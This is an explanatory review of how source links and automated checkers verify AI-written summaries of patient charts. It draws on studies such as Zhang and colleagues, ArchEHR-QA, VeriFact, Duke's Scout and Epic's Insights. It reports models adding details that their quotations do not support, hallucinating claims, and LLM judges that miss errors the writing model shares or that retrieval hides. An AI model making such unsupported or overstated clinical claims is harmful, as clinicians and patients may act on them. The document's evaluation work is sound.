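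Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 language models on this task, using 222 synthetic questions and four sets of guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, not patient charts. Each citation had to name a guideline section and quote from it. The matching rules allowed differences in capital letters, minor symbols and formatting, and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation.

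Checking each quotation against the chart keeps invented quotations from reaching the reader, if the software removes the ones that fail. Most models seldom failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a matching quotation to 98.0% of its claims. Some smaller models did worse, and only 69.0% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5 passed.

An accurate quotation may still support only part of a claim, as was often the case with quotations from Claude Opus 5. In one answer, the model recommended counseling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supports the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start. Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition, and it was by far the most common problem. They also found recommendations that were stronger than the source or covered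 a wider group of patients.

An LLM judge rated 37.1% of all claims from Claude Opus 5 as fully supported by their quotations, compared with 78.3% for the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The judge's labels agreed closely with those of two of the paper's authors on a sample of 70. Most of the missing evidence was in the sections that the models had read, and searching those sections for further quotations raised Claude Opus 5's figure to 85.1%. Most models also did better when instructed to support every point. The main problem for these models was therefore quoting too little, which developers can probably reduce more easily than fabrication.

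Charts would be harder to quote from than guidelines, because clinicians copy so much text from earlier notes. A sentence such as "Patient is not on anticoagulants" might appear in a dozen notes, the oldest written before the patient started apixaban and the newest copied without being checked. An exact match shows that someone wrote the sentence but not that it is still true. If the software opens the first match it finds, the surgeon may also see the wrong date. Recording the note's identifier with the quotation fixes the date, but the text may still be outdated.

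### How much text a link opens

All four methods can link a statement to more or less text, which affects how much the clinician has to read. Verma and colleagues put their references at the end of the summary, each identifying a whole note by type and date. Physicians who tried the summaries valued the references but had to scroll to the bottom to see them, so they asked for references that appeared when they hovered over a statement. The references were also not clickable, so anyone checking a fact had to find the note in the record and then the passage in the note.

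| What the link identifies | Example | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A document | The references of Verma and colleagues | Open the note, find the passage, judge whether it supports the claim |
| A section | A link to the "Assessment and plan" part of a note | Scan the section, then judge |
| A sentence | Click-to-inspect | Read the sentence, look around it for context or further evidence, then judge |
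| A span, meaning an exact stretch of text of any length | Scout's evidence cards; the quotations that Zhang and colleagues required | Read the span, open the note if the context matters, then judge |

Linking to single sentences instead of whole notes can save a lot of time. An average hospital progress note takes about three and a half minutes to read in full. If the five claims in the knee patient's summary each linked to a different note of that length, the surgeon would need almost 18 minutes to read them all, several times as long as the New York clinicians spent on chart review. In practice, she would skim the notes or search them for a word. If the claims linked to single sentences, she could read all five in under a minute, plus the time the notes take to open.

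Shorter passages lose context, however. A link that shows only "Stroke at 62" hides the heading "Mother", just as a copied sentence does. Click-to-inspect handles this well because it highlights the sentence inside the open note, where the heading is usually close by. A quotation shown by itself is quicker to read but easier to misread, and the reader will open the note only if she suspects that something is missing.

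A single sentence may also not contain all the evidence for a statement. Supporting the rise in creatinine takes two passages, and supporting a statement that a patient "has never had" a condition may take the whole chart. For such claims, a link to one sentence can look more conclusive than it is.

### What clinicians thought of click-to-inspect

Parambath and colleagues tested their interface between November 2023 and January 2024 with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians from a range of specialties, and published the results in September 2026. In video calls of about 30 minutes, participants thought aloud as they read summaries of two synthetic charts, one about an ankle injury in the emergency department and the other covering several years of outpatient care.

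Afterwards, participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The mean score was 86.25, with a standard deviation of 7.77. Asked how likely they were to recommend the tool, 22 participants answered 9 or 10 out of 10, and six answered 6 or less. Participants liked being able to check only the statements that mattered to them. Several compared the interface favorably with citations that link to a whole document, which the reader then has to search.

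The ease-of-use ratings are good, but the study didn't measure how accurately or quickly the clinicians checked the summaries, or test whether they would notice an unsupported claim. The team had also refined the summaries beforehand with feedback from clinicians. No group used a different interface for comparison, so remarks about saving time are based on the participants' impressions of other tools. The two made-up charts were also an easy test for the matching software, which in practice would have to handle abbreviations, copied text and notes that disagree.

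The authors disclose a financial interest in the result. Pulpo and Hartman cofounded Abstractive Health, and all three authors own shares in it. The participants volunteered to try a new tool and received a $25 gift card, so they may have judged it more favorably than busy colleagues would. The study is decent evidence that clinicians like using links to single sentences, but Parambath and colleagues write that it cannot determine whether such links help anyone catch errors.

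## How often does the linked passage support the statement?

A source link is useful only if the linked passage supports the statement. Published estimates of how often it does range from 13% to 99%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

### What to count

Four shares describe how good a set of links is:

- Coverage is the share of claims that carry at least one link.
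- Existence is the share of links that open a passage actually present in the source.
- Full support is the share of those existing links whose passage entails the claim.
- Partial support is the share whose passage backs some of the claim and leaves the rest open.

Any other link opens a passage that is irrelevant to the claim or contradicts it. If a claim has several links, the grader should read their passages together. For example, checking a claim that creatinine rose requires both the earlier and later values.

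A citation can be real without supporting the statement. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, told three models to cite an article in PubMed, the main database of medical research, for every claim they made about a set of rare nerve and muscle diseases. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied 577 different article numbers. About 94% of them were real, but only 15.3% led to an article on diseases of that kind. The models cited from memory, so software that is given the patient's notes should do much better.

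The same paper also shows how loosely "support" can be defined. Ahmed and colleagues built their own system on a store of verified articles and had GPT-4.1 compare 200 of its claims with the abstracts they cited. They report 99% agreement, but that figure includes every claim that its abstract did not contradict. The abstracts entailed 53% of the claims.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that work through patient records, gives separate scores for whether a cited record is real and whether the evidence supports the claim.

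### Ten claims, worked through

Here is a longer invented summary for the woman with the bad knee. It includes one fault of each kind, so it is much worse than a real one should be.

| Claim in the summary | What the link opens | Does the passage support the claim? | Does the whole chart bear it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An echocardiogram in March showed normal heart function | The March report, which describes normal function | Fully | Yes |
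| She takes metformin | This month's medication list, which includes it | Fully | Yes |
| Her hemoglobin has fallen since April | Last week's result, 10.1 | In part, because April's value is missing | Yes |
| She is waiting for an MRI scan of her knee | Last week's clinic note: "Awaiting MRI knee" | Fully | No, she had the scan in July |
| She takes no blood thinner | A clinic note from June: "Not on anticoagulants" | No, a June note can't show what she takes now | No, she started apixaban three weeks ago |
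| She had a stroke at 62 | "Stroke at 62", under the heading "Mother" | No | No |
| She has asthma | "No history of asthma" | No, it contradicts the claim | No |
| She had her left hip replaced in 2019 | An X-ray report on her right hip | No | Yes, the surgical report is in the chart |
| She had her gallbladder removed in 2014 | Nothing, because the note number doesn't exist | There is no passage | No |
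| She lives alone | There is no link | There is no passage | Yes, a social worker's note mentions it |

Nine of the ten claims have a link (90% coverage), and eight of those nine links open a real passage (89% existence). Of those eight passages, three fully support their claims (37.5%) and one partly supports its claim (12.5%).

The three fully supported claims make up 37.5% of the claims with working links but only 30% of all claims in the summary, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either number. The rate also depends on how much of the record the grader sees. A grader who gets only the linked sentence, without its heading or date, will also pass the stroke and blood thinner claims, which raises full support from 37.5% to 62.5%.

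None of these figures measures the share of claims that are correct. According to the chart, five of the ten claims are correct, but only two of those five have a link that fully supports them. The claim about the MRI scan is false, even though its link fully supports it.

### What researchers have measured on patient notes

Since 2025, research teams have competed in ArchEHR-QA, a contest to answer patients' questions from real hospital notes. It uses Soni and Demner-Fushman's dataset, in which annotators labeled every note sentence as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Systems must cite the sentences they rely on.

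The organizers score the citations on precision, the share of cited sentences that the annotators had marked, and recall, the share of marked sentences that the system cited. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a system can't score well by citing everything or almost nothing.

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) compares 24 teams on 100 test cases. The best F1 for essential sentences was 58.8, from a precision of 49.6% and a recall of 72.0%. When supplementary sentences also counted as correct, precision ranged from 40.5% to 79.0%, so even at the top of the range about one citation in five pointed to a sentence that the annotators considered irrelevant. A simple system that the organizers built on Meta's Llama 3.3 reached a precision of 83.7%, but it cited less than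 a quarter of the sentences marked as relevant.

Even a citation that scores as correct may not support the claim beside it. The organizers give the example of a patient whose bile duct was blocked by stones and sludge. The patient asked why doctors had recommended ERCP, which reaches the duct with a scope passed through the mouth, over medicine. The system's answer begins by saying that medication alone may not clear the blockage, and it cites the first sentence of the excerpt. That sentence describes the blockage and the tube doctors put in to drain it, but doesn't mention medication. The citation still counts as correct because the annotators had marked that sentence as essential.

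Soni and Demner-Fushman found similar additions when they read individual answers from Llama 4. One answer correctly said that a patient got antibiotics for pneumonia, but added that the decision was based on a chest X-ray showing low oxygen levels. The note doesn't support this, and an X-ray can't measure oxygen.

The 2026 contest included a task much closer to what a source link does. Systems received clinician-written answers and had to find the note sentences behind each statement. The dataset had 167 cases, 147 of them for testing (*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026). In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) report that the five teams on the leaderboard had a precision of 82% to 88% and a recall of 71% to 78%. Their own system ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 five times on each case and kept every link that appeared in at least three runs. Of those links,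 83.6% matched the annotators'.

That is probably the best available estimate of how accurately a current model can link a correct statement to its source in a short note. Between one in eight and one in five links go to a sentence that the annotators did not accept. Linking is harder for a chart summary, partly because the statement itself may be wrong.

In Duke's manual check of Scout, by contrast, only two of 187 claims lacked an appropriate citation. But Duke's staff were evaluating their own tool on five patients, and a citation may have counted as "appropriate" without supporting the whole claim.

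Part of the error in all these scores comes from the graders. Clinicians who reviewed the first set of sentence labels for ArchEHR-QA agreed with 77.1% of them, and another reviewer agreed with 84.7% of the clinicians' versions. When the organizers rescored the 2025 contest with the final labels, the team with the highest F1 dropped from 60.5 to 50.1 and into twelfth place, and another team moved from twelfth to third. Clinicians also disagree about whether a chart supports a claim. In *VeriFact* (2025), which concerns software for checking clinical text, three clinicians agreed on 88.5% of the claims from AI-written text and 73.3% of those from human-written text. A system that matches one set of labels 85% of the time may be about as good as these labels can measure.

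### Fourteen models and four guidelines

Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested quotations from clinical guidelines and reported a separate figure for each stage from link to full support. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions from each of 74 guideline subsections: a direct lookup, a short patient case and a question about how to discuss the topic with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the sections to read, and all 14 models tested received the same ones.

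DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged whether the quotations alone supported each claim. The table gives the share of all claims left after each stage for seven of the models.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a quotation found in the guideline | Supported at least in part | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
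| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 score almost the same on the first three measures, but GPT-5.4 fully supports more than twice as many of its claims. A hospital that tested only whether links exist and open real passages would miss this difference. The support rate also depends on which claims are counted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully supports 44.1% of its claims that have a genuine quotation, but only 24.9% of all its claims.

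Zhang and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim. A long sentence has more details to back up, so it is more likely to be only partly supported. More than half of the Claude Opus 5 claims with genuine quotations had 35 words or more, and 28.1% of these long claims were fully supported, compared with 59.3% of those under 25 words. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 5 at every length, so length doesn't explain all of the difference between the two models.

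The result also depends on the judge. Two researchers checked DeepSeek's labels by hand, and both accepted all 30 claims in their sample that it had called fully supported. Of the 30 it had called partly supported, one researcher accepted four and the other five, so DeepSeek was slightly too strict. Grok 4.3 was stricter still and gave every model a lower figure. Repeating the whole test raised Claude Opus 5 from 37.1% to 43.4%, and instructing it to support every point raised it to 54.0%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between how often models quoted accurately and how often they quoted enough to support the statement remained in every variation.

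Experts write and edit a guideline as a single document that is meant to be consistent, while hundreds of people add to a chart over decades without reconciling their entries. Zhang and colleagues also wrote questions that the guidelines could answer, which they describe as close to a best case. Their judge found only two contradictions among the 7,049 claims with genuine quotations. Contradictions are probably more frequent in charts, where an old note can disagree with a new one.

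### Wrong links that charts produce

Some of the faults in the invented summary come from how clinicians write charts, and some of these are easier for the surgeon to notice than others.

A linked note may have been correct when it was written but since superseded. In the bile duct case, the excerpt first says that doctors did not remove the stones because the patient's blood was clotting too slowly. A later sentence says that clotting had returned to normal and that they took out several stones. If a summary claimed that the stones were still there and linked to the earlier sentence, the passage would appear to support it completely. The date is the only clue, and it helps only a reader who suspects that things have changed.

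Claims that something is absent are especially hard to support with a link, because one passage can't prove them. *CliniCARE-Bench* counts a correctly targeted search that returns nothing as a source the agent has consulted, since an empty result can itself be the finding. A chart tool could similarly show the surgeon which medication records it searched and up to what date.

When clinicians copy old text into a new note, even the note's date doesn't show that the information is out of date. Last week's note lists the patient as waiting for an MRI scan because its author pasted in a paragraph from June, much as in the MRI case at the University of Washington. The surgeon who opens the link sees a recent note that matches the summary word for word. Linking to the earliest copy of a sentence instead of the latest would at least show her how old the information is.

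It is much easier to catch a summary that attributes a relative's illness to the patient or reports a negated finding as present, provided that the reader opens the link and it shows enough text. Templates make both mistakes more likely, since many notes contain long lists of symptoms or conditions under a single heading. Arvan and colleagues had to instruct their model not to cite section headers and symptom checklists as evidence.

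In the hip replacement example, the claim is true but the link is wrong. The error affects only a surgeon who clicks the link. She finds an X-ray of the other hip and has to either search for the surgical report or discard a correct fact that bears on her operation. Arvan and colleagues also warn about conclusions drawn from several sentences, none of which states the conclusion. A system that has to provide a link for such a conclusion will pick a sentence that is only related to it.

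Each ArchEHR-QA case uses an excerpt from a single discharge summary, so the benchmark is a limited test of how tools handle superseded or copied text. A score of 85% on it isn't enough to predict how a tool will handle a chart with several versions of the same fact.

### Supported by the chart, true of the patient

A claim can pass every test in this section and still be false. Suppose the woman with the bad knee stopped taking metformin in the summer and told nobody. If the summary says she takes it, the link opens this month's medication list, which still includes metformin, and nothing in the chart contradicts the claim. Zhang and colleagues note that, with guidelines too, a fully supported claim may rest on an outdated source, and a claim with a poor quotation may be correct.

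Graders therefore need to record support and correctness separately. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) does this for an AI agent that answers questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two reviewers divided 96 answers between them, half of which agreed with the experts' reference answers. They opened the cited documents, with the cited passages highlighted, and judged whether the evidence supported each answer, regardless of whether it was correct. The sample deliberately overrepresents wrong answers (77.8% of the agent's answers in the full run agreed with the experts), so any overall support rate has to be reweighted. Comparing the two halves can still show whether wrong answers come with weaker evidence. If the evidence is equally good, a clinician who opens the link cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

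## Can software check the summary against the chart?

Researchers at Stanford had 25 clinicians label whether patients' charts supported the statements in 200 hospital narratives. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, a clinician would need about an hour and a half to check a Scout answer with 37 claims, the average in Duke's manual check. That is too long for a routine summary, so several teams have written software to make the comparison.

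### How VeriFact checks a claim

The Stanford team collected those labels to test its own program, VeriFact. It can check any text about a patient, whether a person or a model wrote it. The preprint *VeriFact* describes the process:

1. A language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, splits the text into claims with one fact each. On average, a sentence yielded 2.2 claims.
2. The same model splits the patient's notes into short facts. The software stores each fact with its date, the type of note and the type of author.
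3. For each claim, the software searches the stored facts for ones with a similar meaning or the same words. A smaller model then rereads the results beside the claim and ranks them, and the software keeps the best, up to 50.
4. Llama reads the claim with those facts, labels it Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and writes a reason.

Not Supported covers claims that the chart contradicts and claims that it supports only in part. Not Addressed means the chart doesn't mention the matter. A Not Addressed claim is a hallucination if a model wrote it from the chart alone, but a clinician might have added it because the patient had just told them.

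In the preprint's example, Llama summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 claims and labeled 27 of them Supported. It labeled his reported history of heart muscle disease Not Supported, and it found no mention of the vomiting the summary reported. It also rejected the claim that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse, since the nurses' notes show that the tube was for a procedure. As with the ruptured aorta, the summary gave the wrong reason for something that did happen.

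For the woman with the bad knee, the software would be most useful on the gallbladder claim. The search would return the closest facts it could find, perhaps from an old abdominal scan, and none would mention an operation. The judge should then label the claim Not Addressed, which would save the surgeon from searching the whole chart.

### How well it matched the clinicians

The test used the records of 100 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, dated between 2001 and 2012. A hospital doctor had written each patient's "brief hospital course", the section of the discharge summary that describes the stay. The researchers had Llama write a second version from the notes. They split both versions into whole sentences and, separately, into single claims.

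Three clinicians labeled each statement using a PDF of the patient's notes, and the majority label became the reference answer. All three chose different labels for 478 statements, which went to further physicians. The preprint has 13,290 statements, but the final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070, to match the version of the study that NEJM AI published in December 2025.

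| Text | Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Llama | Claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Written by Llama | Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Written by doctors | Claims | 73.3% | 79.2%, with the two negative labels merged |
| Written by doctors | Sentences | 66.6% | 78.5%, with the two negative labels merged |

A blog post about the published study, *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), reports 93.2% agreement with the physicians' consensus, slightly above the preprint's best figure.

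On claims, VeriFact's figure is almost equal to the clinicians' 88.5%. The preprint's abstract suggests that the software is better than the average clinician at this work, but it compares the clinicians' figure for claims with VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences.

VeriFact also had an easier standard to match than the clinicians did. Its labels were compared with a consensus from which voting had removed many individual mistakes, whereas each clinician's labels were compared with another clinician's, and either clinician could be wrong.

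A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two labels, and each clinician is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If that equals 88.5%, *p* is about 94%. A majority of three clinicians would then be right about 99% of the time, and a fourth would match that majority on about 93% of claims, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 90% for the fourth clinician, compared with 92.7% for VeriFact. Clinicians' mistakes aren't really independent, so the estimates for the fourth clinician are approximate. The comparison suggests that VeriFact is somewhat worse than a clinician on single claims and perhaps a little better on whole sentences.

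High agreement is also easier to reach when most claims are true. Llama generated its narratives from the same notes that VeriFact searched, so the chart supported most of their claims. A program that labeled every claim Supported would have scored well without finding any errors.

The clinicians disagreed most about the unsupported claims. Among the claims in Llama's narratives that at least one of the three labeled Not Supported, average agreement was 34.0%. When two clinicians agree and the third dissents, one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33.3%, so all three must rarely have rejected the same claim. The figure is low partly because this selection excludes every claim that all three accepted. Still, the reference answers are least reliable for the claims that a checker is supposed to catch.

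VeriFact was also poor at telling its two negative labels apart. It tended to choose Not Supported where the clinicians chose Not Addressed, and one of its best configurations never used Not Addressed for a sentence that Llama had written. A hospital that only wants to know which claims to doubt can merge the two labels. Merging them raised VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians on the doctors' text by 10 to 15 percentage points.

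The lower scores on doctors' text matter for tools that draft text for a clinician to edit. Doctors add details they learned at the bedside or from notes missing from the dataset. The preprint's authors expect that if clinicians add such details to an AI draft, agreement on claims could fall from 88.8% towards 79.2%.

### Duke checks its judge by hand

Duke adapted VeriFact to monitor Scout, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gao and colleagues ran it on 70 Scout outputs from their trial. The judge flagged 51 claims, 27 as hallucinations and 24 as inaccuracies, and found nothing wrong in 47 outputs. Duke staff then checked every claim in five patients' outputs by hand, including claims the judge had passed.

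| | Staff found it supported | Staff found it unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the claim | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Judge flagged the claim | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Total | 181 | 6 | 187 |

Six of the judge's 17 flags were right, a precision of 35%. Those six included the two true claims that lacked a proper citation, so only four of the 17 flags, or 24%, pointed to something that could have misled a clinician.

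With only 17 flags, the estimated share of flags that are correct is very uncertain (95% Wilson confidence interval, 17% to 59%). The 170 passed claims contained no errors, but the true error rate among passed claims could still be as high as about 1.8%. The judge found all six unsupported claims, but a judge that catches only 60% of unsupported claims would still find all six about one time in 20.

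Even those ranges are probably too narrow, because errors in claims about the same patient tend to occur together. The five outputs also look unusual, since they were 7% of all outputs but contained a third of the flags (17 of 51). The judge may be more or less precise on the rest. Still, the sample shows that a flag from this judge often isn't an error, so Duke could not have accurately reported all 51 flags as mistakes.

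In several false alarms, the judge failed to find evidence in the chart even though Scout had cited it correctly. Duke could presumably fix some of these by always showing the judge the cited passages. In other false alarms, the judge marked Scout's condensed wording as inaccurate when the clinical meaning was right, or flagged the answer for leaving out something the user hadn't asked about.

In most of the real errors, Scout had either used old information that a newer document contradicted or misclassified symptoms in clinical lists. The judge had labeled nine claims as hallucinations, but the staff found no claim that Scout had made up without any related content in the chart.

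### Epic's inpatient summaries

In the largest published test of this kind, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's inpatient Insights, the hospital ward version of its summarizing tool, at a seven-hospital health system. AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026), a conference abstract from Inova Health System, describes the tool as a way to reduce the cognitive burden of inpatient data and speed up chart review. The evaluation was posted as a preprint on medRxiv at the end of August 2026. The figures here come from a blog post about the preprint, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

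The evaluation covered 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters. The researchers built a detector that, like VeriFact, splits each summary into small factual units. They developed it on 30 summaries containing 2,012 units, then tested it on five more containing 295 units, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of units. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in the remaining 671 summaries as hallucinations.

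That is about 4,770 flagged units, or seven in an average 60-unit summary. The Stanford team estimated a little over two unsupported claims per ChatEHR summary. But the two teams used different judges and may have split the text differently, so the figures don't show that Epic's tool is three times worse.

An agreement of 96.95% on 295 units means that the detector and the physicians disagreed on nine. Three percent seems small, but it is a quarter of 11.79%. The true rate is the flagged share, minus the false alarms, plus the errors that the detector missed, all as shares of the total. The result depends on which way the nine disagreements went:

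| If the nine disagreements were | Then the true rate would be about |
|---|---|
| All false alarms | 8.7% |
| Half false alarms, half missed errors | 11.8% |
| All missed errors | 14.8% |

In the first case, about 26% of the flags would be false alarms, far fewer than the 65% at Duke.

The disagreement rate is an estimate from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 5.7%. If it is 5.7%, the true rate of unsupported units could be anywhere from 6% to 17.5%, so the second decimal place in 11.79% is not meaningful. The five summaries may also be unrepresentative, as Duke's five outputs were. Even at 6%, an average summary would contain three or four unsupported units, so the conclusion that the tool often makes unsupported claims is fairly safe.

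Yesil Science describes the flagged units as fabricated, but the numbers don't establish that. At Duke, what the judge flagged as "hallucinations" turned out to be true claims, outdated claims or misread lists. The blog post doesn't specify how the Epic researchers treated a claim that the chart supports only in part, or whether the detector searched the whole chart or only the notes that Epic's software had used.

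That last detail could matter a lot, because the tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Using so few notes isn't a fault in itself, since half the text in a chart may be repetition, and the Oregon eye doctors opened an even smaller share of their patients' notes. But the 11.79% doesn't count omissions, such as an important fact that appeared only in an unused note.

The researchers also had the tool regenerate summaries and compared 385 pairs. Of these, 32.7% had identical text and 37.9% had the same meaning. A clinician who checks the morning's summary has therefore not checked the one a colleague generates in the afternoon. This is a good argument for automated checking, because software, unlike people, can check every new version.

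In the accompanying survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, 46.1% reported using it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. That seems high for a tool with about seven flagged units in each summary, though Yesil Science takes it as a sign of skepticism.

### Does the software remove the need for people?

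The VeriFact researchers write that their program can act as a guardrail with "clinician-level performance in a fully automated and scalable fashion". Duke's hand check offers some support for this. If the judge is right about everything it passes, a person has to look at only 17 claims instead of 187, a reduction of over 90%. But the software can also pass claims that are wrong, and a bigger test against the same chart would not always reveal these errors.

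#### Facts the search doesn't find

The judge receives only the facts the search returns. In the Stanford tests, the number of facts affected accuracy more than any other setting. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. When additional facts changed a label, the new label usually matched the clinicians' consensus.

If the fact that supports a true claim ranks 51st, the judge will flag the claim and waste someone's time. Accepting a false claim is more dangerous. Suppose the summary of the knee patient's chart states that she takes no blood thinner. Copies of the sentence "Not on anticoagulants" from dozens of old notes could fill all 50 places and leave out the one letter about apixaban, and the judge would then label the claim Supported. The facts retrieved for the breathing tube claim in VeriFact's own example include two almost identical sentences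 from nursing notes, which shows how this can begin.

Newer models can read much more text at once, which should make such misses less common. But GPT-4.1, which Duke chose partly for its large context window, still overlooked evidence in the chart.

#### Errors shared by the writer and the judge

In the preprint, one Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims, extracted the facts from the notes and judged the result. The researchers argue that different instructions make the model behave like different agents. Different instructions change the task, but they probably don't correct errors in how the model interprets clinical language.

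For example, if the model takes the line "Stroke at 62" under the heading "Mother" to be about the patient when it writes the summary, it may make the same mistake when it extracts facts from the chart. The software would then store "The patient had a stroke at 62" as a fact, and the judge would find that it matches the summary's false claim. The judge would have only the extracted fact, without the heading that a clinician could see by opening the note.

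The splitting step makes mistakes. Llama's summary of one patient listed several tests, including a heart scan, and then three conditions the tests had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that the heart scan showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart scan can't show.

The preprint did not compare different models as judges, so it can't show how often the writer and the judge make the same mistake. For the final dataset, Chung and colleagues added labels for the same narratives from several other models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Researchers can now measure whether a Llama judge passes more of Llama's errors than the other models do. Llama still did the splitting, however, so changing the judge would not remove errors from that step.

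#### Errors that are already in the chart

According to its preprint, VeriFact treats everything in the chart as true, including wrong diagnoses and outdated copied text. The claim that the knee patient is waiting for an MRI scan would therefore probably pass.

VeriFact attaches a date to each fact, which could help its judge favor newer information. But the researchers' results hardly changed when they presented the facts in chronological order instead of by relevance, and they conclude that the judge made little use of timing. Duke's judge did better, catching some claims based on outdated notes, but it can catch an outdated claim only if it is given a newer document.

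A model might notice that a statement in the chart is medically implausible, even if no other note contradicts it. In a related test, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries and gave them to language models. Their study, published in February 2026, also used health myths from social media and short invented cases, and tested nine models with more than a million prompts. Several models treated the false statements as real medical guidance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI repeats lies*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* adds that current safeguards don't reliably separate fact from fabrication when the false claim appears in familiar clinical language.

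The study did not test models as judges of summaries. A judge that only compares a summary with the chart would be correct to pass a false recommendation that appears in the chart. The study suggests that asking the same judge to look for mistakes in the chart would not reliably solve this problem.

#### Omissions

VeriFact has no label for what a summary leaves out, so it can't catch the missing apixaban. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends a method that can catch some omissions, in which a model draws claims from a reference summary and checks whether the AI's summary contains them. Someone has to write or approve the reference summary first, which is practical for a test set but not for every patient.

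#### The cost of false alarms

Every flag also takes time to check. In Duke's hand-checked outputs, the judge raised an average of 3.4 flags each. At the Stanford labelers' pace of 2.4 minutes per flag, a clinician would need about eight minutes to check them, including more than five on false alarms. Across all 70 outputs, the average was 0.7 flags, which would take less than two minutes. For Epic's inpatient summaries, seven flags would take about 17 minutes, five times as long as the New York clinicians spent on their entire chart review.

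These times probably overestimate how long checking would take with a well-designed tool. The Stanford labelers had to search through PDFs, whereas a flag that comes with a reason and a link to the conflicting passage should take seconds to settle. Flags for claims with no support anywhere in the chart take longer, because the clinician has to search it again to confirm that the judge didn't miss something. Nine of the 17 flags in Duke's sample were of this type.

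A hospital could have the software delete flagged claims so that no one has to check them, and the VeriFact researchers suggest using the scores to reject or revise text. In Duke's sample, deletion would have removed four wrong claims and 13 true ones, including the two that lacked a proper citation. Those 13 were about 7% of the true claims, and a clinician reading the summary would not know that anything was missing. Revising the text is safer if the software checks the new version too. The software could also leave the claims in place and mark them as doubtful, but this helps only if clinicians look at the marks and the marks are usually right.

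A judge with poor precision can still be useful for monitoring a tool. If its false alarm rate is steady, an increase in flags after a software update may mean that the tool has become worse. To know the false alarm rate, the hospital needs people to check some claims by hand. At Duke, clinicians review the outputs for each new use of Scout and add those cases to a reference set. Staff then run the judge on that set at intervals and whenever they change a prompt or a model.

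## What can source links not reveal?

A surgeon can check every statement in a summary by opening its links, but that doesn't tell her what the summary left out, such as the apixaban.

Suppose the surgeon needs ten facts from the chart before she replaces the woman's knee. The summary gives nine of them, each linked to a passage that fully supports it. The ArchEHR-QA organizers apply precision and recall to citations, but the same measures can also describe the summary itself. Its precision is 100%, because the chart supports all nine claims, and its recall is 90%, because it contains nine of the ten facts. The missing fact, recorded in an old hospital letter, is that the woman once had a severe allergic reaction to cefazolin, the antibiotic surgeons usually give before a knee replacement.

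Opening the nine links tests only precision. The surgeon would need the list of ten facts to work out recall, and she can't make that list without reading the chart. Recall also counts every fact equally, so a summary that included the allergy but left out the date of the patient's last knee X-ray would score 90% too. Developers can even keep precision high in ways that lower recall. If the software deletes every claim it can't link, and that removes three of the nine, precision stays at 100% while recall falls to 60%.

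### How often summaries leave something out

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief on one ward at Stanford. Every night the software used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft an account of each patient's hospital stay. It started from the admission history and the latest note, revised the draft against the other notes and added citations. The 11 doctors on the ward used the draft in the discharge summary for 57% of the 384 discharges.

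The doctors gave safety feedback on 100 drafts and noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The omissions mostly involved plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that the draft mentioned but didn't stress enough. The doctors rated 88% of the drafts as having no potential for harm. According to the study, the omissions were identifiable on review and did not change immediate decisions.

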